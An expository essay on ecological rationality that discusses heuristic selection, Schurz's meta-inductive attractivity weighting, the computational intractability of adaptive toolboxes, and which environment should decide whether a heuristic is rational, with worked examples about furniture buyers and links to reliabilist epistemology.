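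Suppose take-the-best is right in 90% of problems where one cue is far more important than the rest, but in only 60% of the others, while the weighted sum is right in 80% of both kinds. If the two kinds are equally common, take-the-best is right 75% of the time overall, compared with 80% for the weighted sum. A person who learns only each rule's overall accuracy will come to prefer the weighted sum, but could be right 85% of the time by recognising the two kinds of problem and using the better rule for each.

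Lieder and Griffiths fitted their model to published data and ran a new experiment. They found that the older models could explain how people adapt when all problems are of one type. Their own model could also explain how people cope with a mixture of types and switch flexibly when the situation changes.

This kind of learning helps only if the new situation looks different in a way that the person has already linked to a rule. A mushroom picker who has learned to use separate rules for pine and birch woods can switch as soon as the trees change. In Bröder and Schiffer's game, the kinds of companies and cues stayed the same, and only the payoffs changed. The features would have given little sign of the change, so even a person who learns from features would have had to learn from the results.

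### Schurz's dilemma

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks ecological rationality faces a dilemma if psychologists try to spare people this learning by listing which heuristic suits which environment. Schurz (2014) explains in *Cognitive success* that a complete and correct list would itself be a universal method: identify the environment, then use the heuristic listed for it. Rationality would then no longer depend on the environment, but defenders of ecological rationality hold that it does. If there is no such list, they have not explained how people choose the right heuristic.

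No method of prediction is best in every environment, not even one that switches between heuristics. For any method of predicting whether it will rain tomorrow, there could be a place where the weather is always the opposite of what the method predicts. Someone there who happened to guess the actual sequence of wet and dry days would do better. Such a place is very unlikely, but because it is possible, any claim that a method is best requires some assumption about the environment.

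The existing partial lists also have practical problems. One guideline is to use the recognition heuristic if recognition validity is above 0.5, but Schurz objects that a person can learn this validity only in retrospect. The advice is also wrong for anyone who has a better method available. Another guideline is that take-the-best suits environments with redundant cues, but it can do poorly in those environments and well in environments without redundant cues.

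The dilemma is less damaging than it sounds, because Gigerenzer and his colleagues accept that no method is best everywhere and do not claim to have a complete list. A partial list can still be useful, just as a doctor can use a treatment guide that omits rare diseases. But the list doesn't help a person who cannot tell which environment they are in, and Schurz points out that changes are often impossible to recognise or foresee. Such a person needs a way to choose between rules by their results.

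### Weighting methods by their success

Meta-induction means choosing or weighting prediction methods by their success so far. The simplest version is to copy whichever method has the best record. This can fail badly if the method that is right keeps changing. Suppose method B is right on odd days and method A on even days, and a person copies the one with more successes, choosing A if they are level. On day 1 the person copies A, which is wrong. B now leads, so on day 2 the person copies B, which is wrong. The methods are then level again and the pattern repeats, so the person is always wrong even though each method is right half the time.

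Schurz recommends attractivity weighting, which uses an average of the methods that have done better than the average itself. Predictions and outcomes are numbers from 0 to 1, and the score for a prediction is 1 minus its distance from the outcome. After each round, every method has an attractivity:

attractivity = the method's average score − the average score of attractivity weighting

If the difference is negative, the attractivity is 0. The next prediction is the average of all the methods' predictions, weighted by attractivity:

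prediction = sum of (attractivity × method's prediction) / sum of attractivities

If no method is attractive, the person copies the one with the highest validity.

Suppose three weather forecasters have average scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the person combining their forecasts averages 0.6. The forecasters' attractivities are then 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the best forecaster gets two-thirds of the weight and the second-best gets one-third. If the best forecaster predicts rain (1) and the second-best predicts no rain (0), the combined forecast is 0.67.

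In any environment, the person's long-run average score is at least as good as that of the best method available to them. After n rounds with k methods, their average score is at most the square root of k/n below the best method's. With four methods, this gap is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

The proof is short. Call a method's total score minus the person's total score its lead. If a method has a positive lead, the square of that lead changes in the next round as follows:

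(new lead)² = (old lead)² + 2 × old lead × change + change²

We add this up over all methods, counting negative leads as zero. The middle terms add up to zero or less, because the weights are proportional to the old leads and an averaged prediction never scores lower than the average of the separate scores. No change is larger than 1, so the sum of the squares grows by at most k per round and is at most k × n after n rounds. The largest lead is then at most the square root of k × n, or the square root of k/n per round.

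The guarantee depends on how people score predictions. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella can act on a forecast of 0.67 only by taking the umbrella with a probability of 67%. Sterkenburg notes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that in such cases the guarantee holds only for the expected score. It also assumes that the event being predicted does not depend on the result of the random choice.

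Attractivity weighting requires a person to score every method in every round, including the ones they ignored. In Rieskamp and Otto's model, people learn only about the rule they used, which is one reason they switch slowly. They can avoid that problem if they can find out afterwards what their other rules would have predicted.

### A test on 20 data sets

A guarantee of coming within 0.2 of the best method after 100 rounds is of little use to people who need good predictions sooner. Thorn and Schurz therefore tested attractivity weighting on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. For each data set, they put all the pairs of objects in random order, had each method judge the pairs in turn, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each cue counted as a prediction method.

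Take-the-best usually did slightly better than attractivity weighting, but only four data sets showed an average lead above 0.01 at any stage. The two made the same prediction 98% of the time. Take-the-best looked up 2.3 cues per prediction on average, and attractivity weighting 2.5.

Neither suits an environment where a person should combine many cues. Thorn and Schurz therefore added tallying, regression and another weighted rule to the methods that attractivity weighting could draw on. This version soon came close to the best single method, usually regression, but looked up 7.1 cues per prediction. It fits the division of labour Schurz proposed, in which people add to the toolbox any method that does better in some environment, and use attractivity weighting to choose among the methods. They keep the general guarantee and can also benefit from the specialised method.

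The simulation shows that the guarantee need not reduce accuracy in the short run. But each sequence of pairs came from one fixed data set in random order, so the simulation did not test adaptation to change. The close match also makes psychological experiments harder to interpret, because someone whose choices fit take-the-best may be using something like attractivity weighting. Thorn and Schurz argue that existing experiments cannot distinguish the two.

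### When the best method changes

Suppose method A is always right for 500 rounds and always wrong for the next 500, while method B does the reverse. Each is right half the time over the 1,000 rounds, so the guaranteed score is only about 50%. Someone who switched from A to B after round 500 would have scored 100%.

Attractivity weighting does no better than its guarantee here. It predicts 0.5 in the first round, which puts it half a point behind A, and then copies A for the rest of the first half. When A starts to fail, attractivity weighting fails with it and stays exactly half a point behind, so A remains attractive. B failed 500 times in the first half, so it becomes attractive only after the last round. Attractivity weighting finishes with a score of 49.95%.

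Schurz uses the guarantee to try to answer David Hume's question of why people are justified in expecting the future to resemble the past. He argues that scientific methods have been the most successful so far, so a person who weights methods by success should follow them. Sterkenburg thinks this argument can at best justify following scientific methods for now, not believing that they will remain the best.

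Computer scientists have designed algorithms that track which of several prediction methods is best as conditions change. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth described a well-known one in 1998. It reduces the weight of methods that do badly, then moves a small share of every method's weight to the others. This keeps every method's weight from shrinking to almost nothing, so a neglected method can regain weight quickly when it starts to do well.

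In the example, the user could halve the weight of the method that was wrong and then move 1% of each method's weight to the other. During the first 500 rounds, B's weight settles at about 2%. Once B becomes the better method, its weight passes 50% within seven rounds. The user scores about 97% over the 1,000 rounds. If the user only halved weights, B would need all of the last 500 rounds to catch up.

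The drawback of sharing weight is lower accuracy when nothing changes. If A were right in all 1,000 rounds, attractivity weighting would score 99.95%, but sharing weight would score about 98% because B would always keep some influence. The user also has to decide how much weight to share, ideally knowing roughly how often the best method changes.

Allowing for switches also weakens the guarantee. Sterkenburg describes weighting methods whose worst shortfall, with k methods and n rounds, is roughly the square root of ln(k)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. With two methods and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.03. To compete with people who may switch once, we can treat every possible plan, such as "A until round 500, then B", as a separate method. There are 2,000 such plans, which raises the shortfall to about 0.09. With up to ten switches it is about 0.23. If switches are allowed in every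 round, it is 0.83, which is useless as a guarantee.

Luck creates a similar conflict between speed and accuracy. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 60%, independently of each other. A person who follows whoever did better over the last five forecasts, and tosses a coin if they are level, will follow the worse forecaster about a quarter of the time. Using the last 50 forecasts reduces this to about 1%. But if the two forecasters swap accuracies, a person using the last five will typically favour the new best one after about three forecasts, compared with about 25 for a person using the last 50. The better number to use depends on how often such swaps occur, so the person again needs to know something about the environment.

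### How hard it is to find a good toolbox

Even someone who tracks changes perfectly can do only as well as the best rules they already have. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* that evolution, culture and learning don't fully explain how people come to have good rules, because finding an adequate set of heuristics is computationally intractable.

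They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with certain features and certain satisfactory actions. A heuristic is an ordered list of instructions such as "if you see smoke, leave", with a default action if none of them applies. Take-the-best can be written in this form, but tallying cannot. A toolbox consists of several heuristics and a selector, which is a similar list that picks the heuristic to use. A toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action.

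The task is to find a toolbox that reaches some minimum share, within limits on the number and length of its heuristics. The number of possible toolboxes grows extremely fast, reaching about 56 million with only five features and ten actions. That alone does not make the task intractable, since a navigation app can find the shortest route without checking every possible one.

Rich and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard by linking it to a known problem. In one version of that problem, a county wants to put fire stations in k of its towns so that every town either has a station or borders one that does. Nobody knows a method that solves this quickly for every map. We can turn the map into an environment by giving each town a situation in which a person should raise the alarm, and where the features present are that town and its neighbours. One more situation has no features, and in it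 the person should do nothing.

A heuristic that checks k features can handle all the situations only if every town's situation has at least one of those features. Otherwise, someone using the heuristic couldn't tell some town's situation from the quiet one. The k features therefore correspond to k towns where the county can put its stations. A fast way to find such heuristics would also be a fast way to place fire stations.

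The task remains hard even if an adequate toolbox is known to exist. It also remains hard if the environment changes by only one feature, situation or action at a time and the person starts with a toolbox that was adequate before the change. This second result holds because, if each repair were easy, someone could solve the original problem quickly by building up the environment piece by piece and repairing the toolbox after every step. A small change in the environment can require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, so a person who makes only small improvements can get stuck.

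These results assume that P is not equal to NP. Informally, this means that for some problems whose solutions are easy to check, no method always finds a solution in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The results also assume that the toolbox must reach a minimum level of success. Rich and colleagues say that this level can be low, but that without one, even someone who always acted badly would count as rational. If there are only two actions and exactly one is right in each situation, however, a person can be right at least half the time by always choosing the one that is right more often. A low minimum can therefore be hard to reach only in environments less convenient than this one.

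One reply is that evolution was lucky. Rich and colleagues compare this to a coin that lands tails 100 times in a row. The coin could be fair, but nobody would accept luck as the explanation without checking it. Humans would also have to be lucky again after every change in the environment. Another reply is that people plainly use heuristics successfully. Rich and colleagues respond that researchers chose many of the successful examples themselves, and that an environment to suit a given heuristic is easy to find.

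A stronger objection is that the proof concerns the worst case. Finding a good toolbox could be hard in some contrived environments and easy in every environment people have lived in. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility but think defenders of the toolbox should then identify what makes real environments easy. They do not conclude that people lack a toolbox or that a rival theory avoids the problem. Bayesian reasoning, for example, is also intractable in general.

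If both the number of heuristics in a toolbox and their length have fixed limits, checking every possible toolbox takes only polynomial time, though this may still be far too long. A toolbox with five heuristics of three cues each, and a selector with four, has 19 places for cues, so with 100 features there are 10³⁸ ways to fill them. But a person looking for one rule with three cues out of 20 has to compare only 6,840 ordered sets of cues. People could plausibly find good rules for single tasks by trial and error and by copying one another, even if no process reliably produces a good toolbox for everything at once.

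## Can a heuristic be rational if its success depends on one environment?

Even people with good rules and a sensible way of switching between them sometimes keep using a rule after it has stopped working, because it takes time to notice. It is unclear whether this makes them irrational. On the ecological view, a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits its environment, so the answer depends on which environment counts.

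Consider three buyers of old furniture who often have to judge which of two chests of drawers is older:

- Ana picks the chest with hand-cut joints over the one with machine-cut joints. A restorer has checked 100 of her choices and found that 90 were right. Nothing at her market has changed.
- Ben uses the same rule at another market and has the same record. But last week a workshop there began to sell new chests with hand-cut joints, and his rule is now right only half the time. Ben cannot tell the new joints from old ones.
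- Carla picks the heavier chest and has never checked whether this works. It used to be no better than guessing. Then a dealer at her market began to sell lightweight copies, and now she is right 90% of the time.

The problem can be put as an argument:

1. It is rational to use a heuristic if it fits the user's environment.
2. The user's evidence that it fits comes from past cases.
3. The present environment may differ from the past one without the user being able to tell.
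4. Therefore a user with excellent evidence may have a heuristic that does not fit, and a user with no evidence may have one that does.

Anyone who accepts this must say what "environment" means in the first premise. If it means the past environment, Ana and Ben are rational and Carla is not. If it means the present one, Ana and Carla are rational and Ben is not. It could also mean a class of environments, in which case who is rational depends on the class.

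### Judging by the past

Ben can apply the past standard because he knows his own record. It also treats him and Ana alike, which seems fair because they have the same evidence. But meeting the standard doesn't guarantee success. Ben meets it and is still wrong about half the pairs, and the turkey met it just before being killed for Thanksgiving.

*The roots of rationality*, a survey by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues of how people and other organisms adapt, gives a more realistic case. Children who grow up in hostile homes become quick to detect threats, and they stay that way long after they move to another home. Their vigilance suited the first home, but judging it by how well it worked there doesn't tell us whether it helps them in the second.

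Past success makes future success likely if the future resembles the past, but a good record cannot establish that resemblance without assuming it. In 2019, Schurz and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig showed that if such circular arguments counted as support, they would support opposite methods. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can say that this has worked so far. But someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened before can reply that their method has always failed, so by their own method it should now succeed.

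### Judging by the present

Gigerenzer, who sees rationality as a match between mind and world, comes closer to the present standard. In *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, Dusi quotes a more precise definition by Henry Brighton and Peter Todd. Under this definition, a method is ecologically rational relative to another method in a given environment if it does better there on some criterion. The criterion is usually accuracy, but it can be speed or the amount of information used.

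On this definition, "Ben's rule is rational" is incomplete without an environment, just as "the station is nearer" is incomplete without a point of comparison. Suppose Ben could also pick the older chest by the wear on the drawer runners, a method that is right 75% of the time at any market. Judged by accuracy, the joints rule is then rational at Ana's market, where it does better than that, and irrational at Ben's, where it does worse. These verdicts are consistent, and the definition is enough for a researcher who can describe both markets.

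Ben does need more, since a list of which heuristic suits which environment cannot help someone who is mistaken about his own.

Gigerenzer himself objects to standards that nobody can meet. He notes that a person with consistent preferences among a billion websites would have to get about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons right, more than any mind or machine could check. A similar objection applies to the present standard, since Ben cannot check whether he meets it. A defender can answer that Ben is able to go by the wear on the runners and merely doesn't know that he should. That is true, but then people can be rational by accident, as Carla is.

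Rich and colleagues describe the same tension for anyone who wants to base standards of rationality on facts about real people. People must be able to meet the standard, but it must not be so low that whatever they do meets it. The present standard can be too hard for people to meet, while the past standard can be too low.

Anastasia Kozyreva and Hertwig treat uncertainty as a property of a person and an environment together, which offers a way to weaken the third premise. A restorer might see from the tool marks that the joints at Ben's market are new, so the change is hidden from Ben but not from everyone. The restorer and Ben can therefore need different rules in the same market.

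This seems right, and it means that a full description of a rule's environment must include what its user can perceive and find out. But it leaves open how much a user *ought* to find out. If only what Ben actually notices counts, a careless buyer faces an easier standard than a careful one.

### Norms that hold everywhere

Some philosophers and psychologists avoid the choice by defending norms that hold in every environment. The usual candidates are the rules of logic and probability, which require a person's beliefs to be coherent, or free of conflict with one another.

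The standard argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose a buyer knows that exactly one of two chests is the older, yet gives each a 60% chance of being that one. On these odds, the buyer should consider £6 a fair price for a bet that pays £10 if the first chest is older, and for the same bet on the second. A buyer who takes both bets pays £12 and gets back £10, whichever chest is older and however the furniture market changes.

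Critics reply that coherence guarantees too little. Schurz imagines a gambler who believes that a normal die is as likely to show a six as not, and who accepts even odds on a six. On average she loses five rolls out of six, or about 67p for every £1 she bets. Her probabilities for a six and for any other result add up to one, so she remains coherent even when she has lost all her money.

Defenders can say that coherence was only meant as a minimum requirement, and Schurz agrees that it is one. Many Bayesians add the rule that people who know how often something happens should match their degree of belief to that frequency. If people follow this rule, their beliefs will approach the true frequencies as their evidence grows, whatever they believed at first.

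But the frequencies have to stay the same. If Ben applies Laplace's rule to his 90 successes in 100, he expects to be right 89% of the time. After 20 more purchases in the changed market, half of them mistakes, he still expects to be right 83% of the time, although the true figure is now 50%. A buyer who had assumed from the start that copies might arrive would have lost confidence much faster. Both buyers' beliefs are coherent, and the rules of probability don't determine which of them began with the better assumption.

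How much incoherence harms people in practice is an empirical question. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reviewed the literature in 2016 and found more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences, none of which showed anyone being repeatedly exploited as a result. This is weaker evidence that incoherence is harmless than it sounds, because few researchers had looked for harm. Of more than 1,000 articles on another kind of inconsistency, only four tested whether it harmed people. Bhui and colleagues cite studies in which more coherent people were also more accurate.

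Rules of logic have a related limitation. If all chests with hand-cut joints are old, and this chest has hand-cut joints, then it is old. The inference is valid at every market, but it is useful only to someone who knows that the first statement has no exceptions. Schurz and Hertwig point out that such statements are rare outside mathematics.

### Choosing a class of environments

No rule for making predictions can hold everywhere, as logic does. Suppose a forecaster uses the weather on two days to predict whether the third will be wet or dry. There are eight possible sequences of wet and dry days. Whatever the first two days were like, the third can go either way, so the forecast is right in exactly four of the eight sequences. If all sequences counted equally, every method would be right half the time. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems in computer science. A class of environments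 can favour one method over another only if it leaves out some possibilities or gives them less weight.

The weights can decide the matter. The joints rule is right 90% of the time at ordinary markets and 50% at markets with convincing copies. If a share q of markets have such copies, its average accuracy in per cent is

90 − 40q

Judging by the wear on the runners is right 75% of the time everywhere, so the joints rule is better on average if q is below 37.5%. Someone who cares only about the worst case will prefer the runners rule however rare the copies are. So people who agree on the facts and on the list of markets can still disagree about which rule is rational.

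Schurz and Hertwig take the class from a method's purpose. They rate a method by its cognitive success:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

A method's applicability is the share of its intended targets for which it gives a prediction. Its ecological validity is the average score of those predictions, where a prediction scores lower the further it is from the truth. The product of the two is the method's total score divided by the number of intended targets.

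Schurz and Thorn used simulations to compare four systems for reasoning with statements that have exceptions, such as "birds normally fly". Each simulated world had four yes-or-no properties. The systems started from the same four statements, each true in at least 70% of cases, and tried to derive 460 others along with their probabilities. The score measured how much closer a system's answers were to the truth than guesses would have been.

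| System | Validity | Applicability | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.92 | 1.0% | 0.009 |
| P | 0.82 | 1.4% | 0.011 |
| Z | 0.47 | 10.5% | 0.049 |
| QC | 0.08 | 22.9% | 0.018 |

System O is the most cautious. From "birds normally fly" it allows little more than restatements, such as that birds that are either male or not male normally fly. System Z treats a property as irrelevant unless there is reason to think otherwise, so it allows the inference that male birds fly. System QC treats the statement as if it had no exceptions, so it allows the inference that things that cannot fly are not birds. System Z has about half the validity of System O, but it gives an answer ten times as often and is more than five times as successful. The four systems ranked in the same order under three other scoring methods.

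Schurz and Hertwig infer a method's intended targets from what people in general use it for, so individual users cannot improve its rating by excluding hard cases. A hammer's rating, for example, should reflect how well it drives hard nails, though not its inability to drill holes.

This answers the question clearly for the rule but hardly at all for Ben. If buyers use the joints rule at 50 markets of equal size and only one market has copies, the rule's average accuracy is 89.2%. That average is excellent, but it does not help the one buyer in fifty who is at the market with copies.

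The product also counts making no prediction much like making a wrong one, since in the usual scoring the worst possible prediction and no prediction both earn zero. A mushroom picker who judges only the 20% of species in a forest that they can identify, and is always right about those, has a cognitive success of 0.2. Another picker who judges every mushroom and is right 95% of the time scores 0.95, but will probably be poisoned before long. Schurz and Hertwig let the scoring depend on the task and separate cognitive success from practical success. For tasks like this one, though, the score for a bad mistake would have to be well below zero.

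### Reliability that lasts across environments

In *Strategic Reliabilism*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout (2008) make breadth a requirement of good reasoning. They rate a way of reasoning by how reliable it is, how much effort it takes, and whether it deals with matters important to the reasoner. Its reliability is the share of its judgements that are true across its "expected range", the problems the reasoner can expect to use it on, given their habits and environment.

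They also want the reliability to be robust, meaning that the method should apply to many problems and be about equally reliable across the kinds of problem that the reasoner can tell apart beforehand. Colour vision is normally excellent but poor under some artificial light. People can see what sort of light they are in, so they can stop trusting their colour judgements when the light is unsuitable.

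There is often a trade-off between the two parts. Suppose 80% of the pairs Ana judges are oak and 20% are pine, and her rule is right for 95% of the oak pairs and 70% of the pine pairs. It is then right for 90% of all pairs. If she uses it only for oak, it is right 95% of the time but gives her no answer for one pair in five. A restriction like this also makes the rule harder to use, because she has to check the wood first.

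Bishop and Trout count only differences that a reasoner can detect in advance, so people can follow their standard, but this also limits what robustness guarantees. Ben can tell oak from pine but not a market with copies from a market without, so the copies don't make his rule any less consistent in their sense. They can count against it only by lowering its reliability over the expected range. It is unclear whether they do, because "the problems he can expect to face" could mean the problems that await him, as on the present standard, or those he has reason to anticipate, as on the past one.

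Jonathan Weinberg raised a more practical worry, that people can calculate reliability, effort and importance for only a few well-studied tasks. Bishop and Trout answer that rival theories are no easier to apply, because checking whether a belief coheres with everything else a person believes is also extremely hard. Buckareff (2009), in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology*, objects that their epistemology is incomplete and cannot deal with many of the subject's central questions, such as whether a particular belief is justified. Bishop and Trout assess ways of forming beliefs, and can assess a particular belief only by also assuming that it is as good as the reasoning behind it.

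### The parallel with reliabilism

Philosophers have debated much the same choice of environment since the late 1970s, when Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, ranks it among the leading theories of justification. It explains why justification is connected to truth, and it fits a scientific picture of the world. Beddor also grants that it faces well-known problems, and two of them bear directly on heuristics.

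One comes from Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen, who in 1983 asked readers to imagine someone whose experiences are exactly like ours but are produced by a powerful demon. When this person seems to see a table, they believe there is one. That belief is false, as are nearly all the others formed this way, so the process is unreliable. Yet the deceived person reasons as well as we do from the same experiences, and it seems wrong to call our beliefs justified and theirs not. Ben's case is a mild and realistic version, with a furniture workshop in place of the demon.

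Goldman answered in 1986 that a process should be judged by its reliability in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so the deceived thinker's beliefs count as justified. Likewise, Ben is justified if markets normally have no convincing copies.

This is a class standard, so it needs a definition of "normal". If what is normal depends on what people generally believe, a widespread error can make a bad method count as justified. Lenders who took it as normal for American house prices to rise would have been justified in lending on that basis in 2007. Goldman gave up the normal-worlds account two years after proposing it. He then distinguished strong justification, which requires an actually reliable process, from weak justification, which a person can have by being blameless.

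Dusi thinks the idea of normal conditions is worth keeping because it blocks some standard objections. But he thinks it is not enough, because a method such as take-the-best can be reliable in one normal environment and unreliable in another. Dusi therefore proposes judging a process relative to the environment in which someone reasons, and argues that this version of reliabilism suits ecological rationality better than the original. It matches how psychologists report their results, but still leaves open which environment a person like Ben is reasoning in.

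The other problem is how finely to describe a process. The process behind Ben's belief that one chest is older can be described as looking at things, judging furniture, judging furniture by its joints, or judging furniture by its joints at that market in that week. All four descriptions are true, but looking at things may produce correct beliefs 99% of the time, and judging furniture by its joints at that market in that week only 50%. A reliabilist has to say which figure counts. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that nobody had found a principled way to choose, and they called this the generality problem.

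Environments raise the same difficulty. If we describe the environment too narrowly, it contains only a single pair of chests, about which the rule is either right or wrong, so every true belief counts as reliable and every false one as unreliable. If we describe it too broadly, Ben's market is averaged in with many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains that theories of knowledge differ in a similar way. Some require a method to be reliable across all or many of its uses, others consider situations closely linked to the case in hand, and Goldman's 1986 account required both kinds of reliability.

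Bishop and Trout's restriction to detectable differences suggests that, when judging a person, we should divide environments only as finely as that person could with reasonable care. Ben's environment is then the set of markets he could not tell apart from his own, weighted by how common each is. By this measure, he is as rational as Ana.

He still has to know roughly how common the copies are, which requires evidence from outside his own record. Suppose dealers elsewhere tell him that about one market in 20 has them at any time. The joints rule is then right 88% of the time on average across markets that look like his, well above the 75% he would get from the wear on the runners. The dealers' figure also describes the past and could go out of date. Nobody can remove that risk, but a record of how often such rules have failed at many markets is better evidence than one market's unbroken run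 of success.

### Judging the rule, judging the user and giving advice

Much of the disagreement comes from using one standard to judge a rule, to judge the person who uses it and to advise that person on what to do next. The three conclusions can differ without contradicting one another.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule work at this market now? | Yes | No | Yes |
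| Did the buyer have good reason to use it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What would a well-informed adviser recommend? | Carry on | Go by the wear on the runners | Carry on, but start checking |

A rule's rationality depends on the environment in which someone is using it, and Gigerenzer's comparative definition works well for judging it. The user's rationality depends on the evidence they had or could reasonably have obtained. Bhui and colleagues describe a similar distinction, which they take from Herbert Simon. Behaviour is substantively rational if it achieves a person's goals under the given constraints, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Ben's behaviour is procedurally rational but does not achieve his goals. Carla's achieves her goals without appropriate deliberation, and will stop achieving them if the dealer leaves.

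How long Ben's excuse lasts depends on his feedback. Bhui and colleagues call an environment "kind" if feedback is prompt, complete and clear, and "wicked" if it is delayed, missing or misleading. Suppose the restorer examines every chest that Ben buys, and Ben starts from a 5% chance that copies are about. A mistake is five times as likely with copies about as without them (0.5/0.1), and a correct choice is five-ninths as likely (0.5/0.9), so two mistakes in three purchases would raise that chance to 42%. The joints rule stops being the better choice at 37.5%, so by then he would be at fault for keeping it. If nobody ever tells him how old his chests really were, he could keep using the rule for years without being at fault.

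Advice depends on what the adviser knows. Someone who has seen the new workshop should tell Ben to change his rule at once, which implies no criticism of what he did last week. An adviser who knows no more than Ben can still help him decide whether to look into it. If Ben judges 40 pairs a year and loses £50 on each mistake, switching rules at a market with copies would prevent 10 mistakes and save him £500 a year. The chance of copies is 5%, so a reliable check is worth up to £25 a year to him. If one market in five had copies, it would be worth up to £100 a year. Skipping the check can therefore be rational in a stable trade but irrational in an unstable one, even for two people with identical records.

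Some philosophers doubt that epistemology should give advice. Conee holds that whether a belief is advisable has nothing to do with whether it is justified. Bishop and Trout reply that, other things being equal, a theory that provides both evaluations and advice is better than one that provides only evaluations. Both sides can be partly right. Ben can't decide what to do tomorrow just from the verdict that he was justified, but he does need the facts behind it, such as how often copies appear and how soon he would find out.

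Bishop and Trout's advice about planning shows how hard it is to allow for change. People regularly underestimate how long a project will take, and the Sydney Opera House was finished ten years later than projected. Bishop and Trout recommend starting from how long similar projects took and adjusting only for whatever is unusual this time. They warn that people misuse the adjustment. An author who has been slow before will recall that the children were young then and the teaching load heavier, but will not think of the new things that could go wrong. People who believe that conditions have changed should therefore ask whether they would have noticed an unwelcome change just as quickly.

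Knowing why a rule works gives some protection when the environment changes. Bhui and colleagues cite a theorem that an agent can adapt well to change only if it has learned roughly what causes what in its world, even if that knowledge is only implicit. A single rule can survive a particular change even if its user doesn't know why it works, as recency did when swine flu arrived. But a buyer who knows why hand-cut joints reveal a chest's age can watch for anyone still cutting them, and a driver who knows why car parks help in judging restaurants can watch for new gyms.
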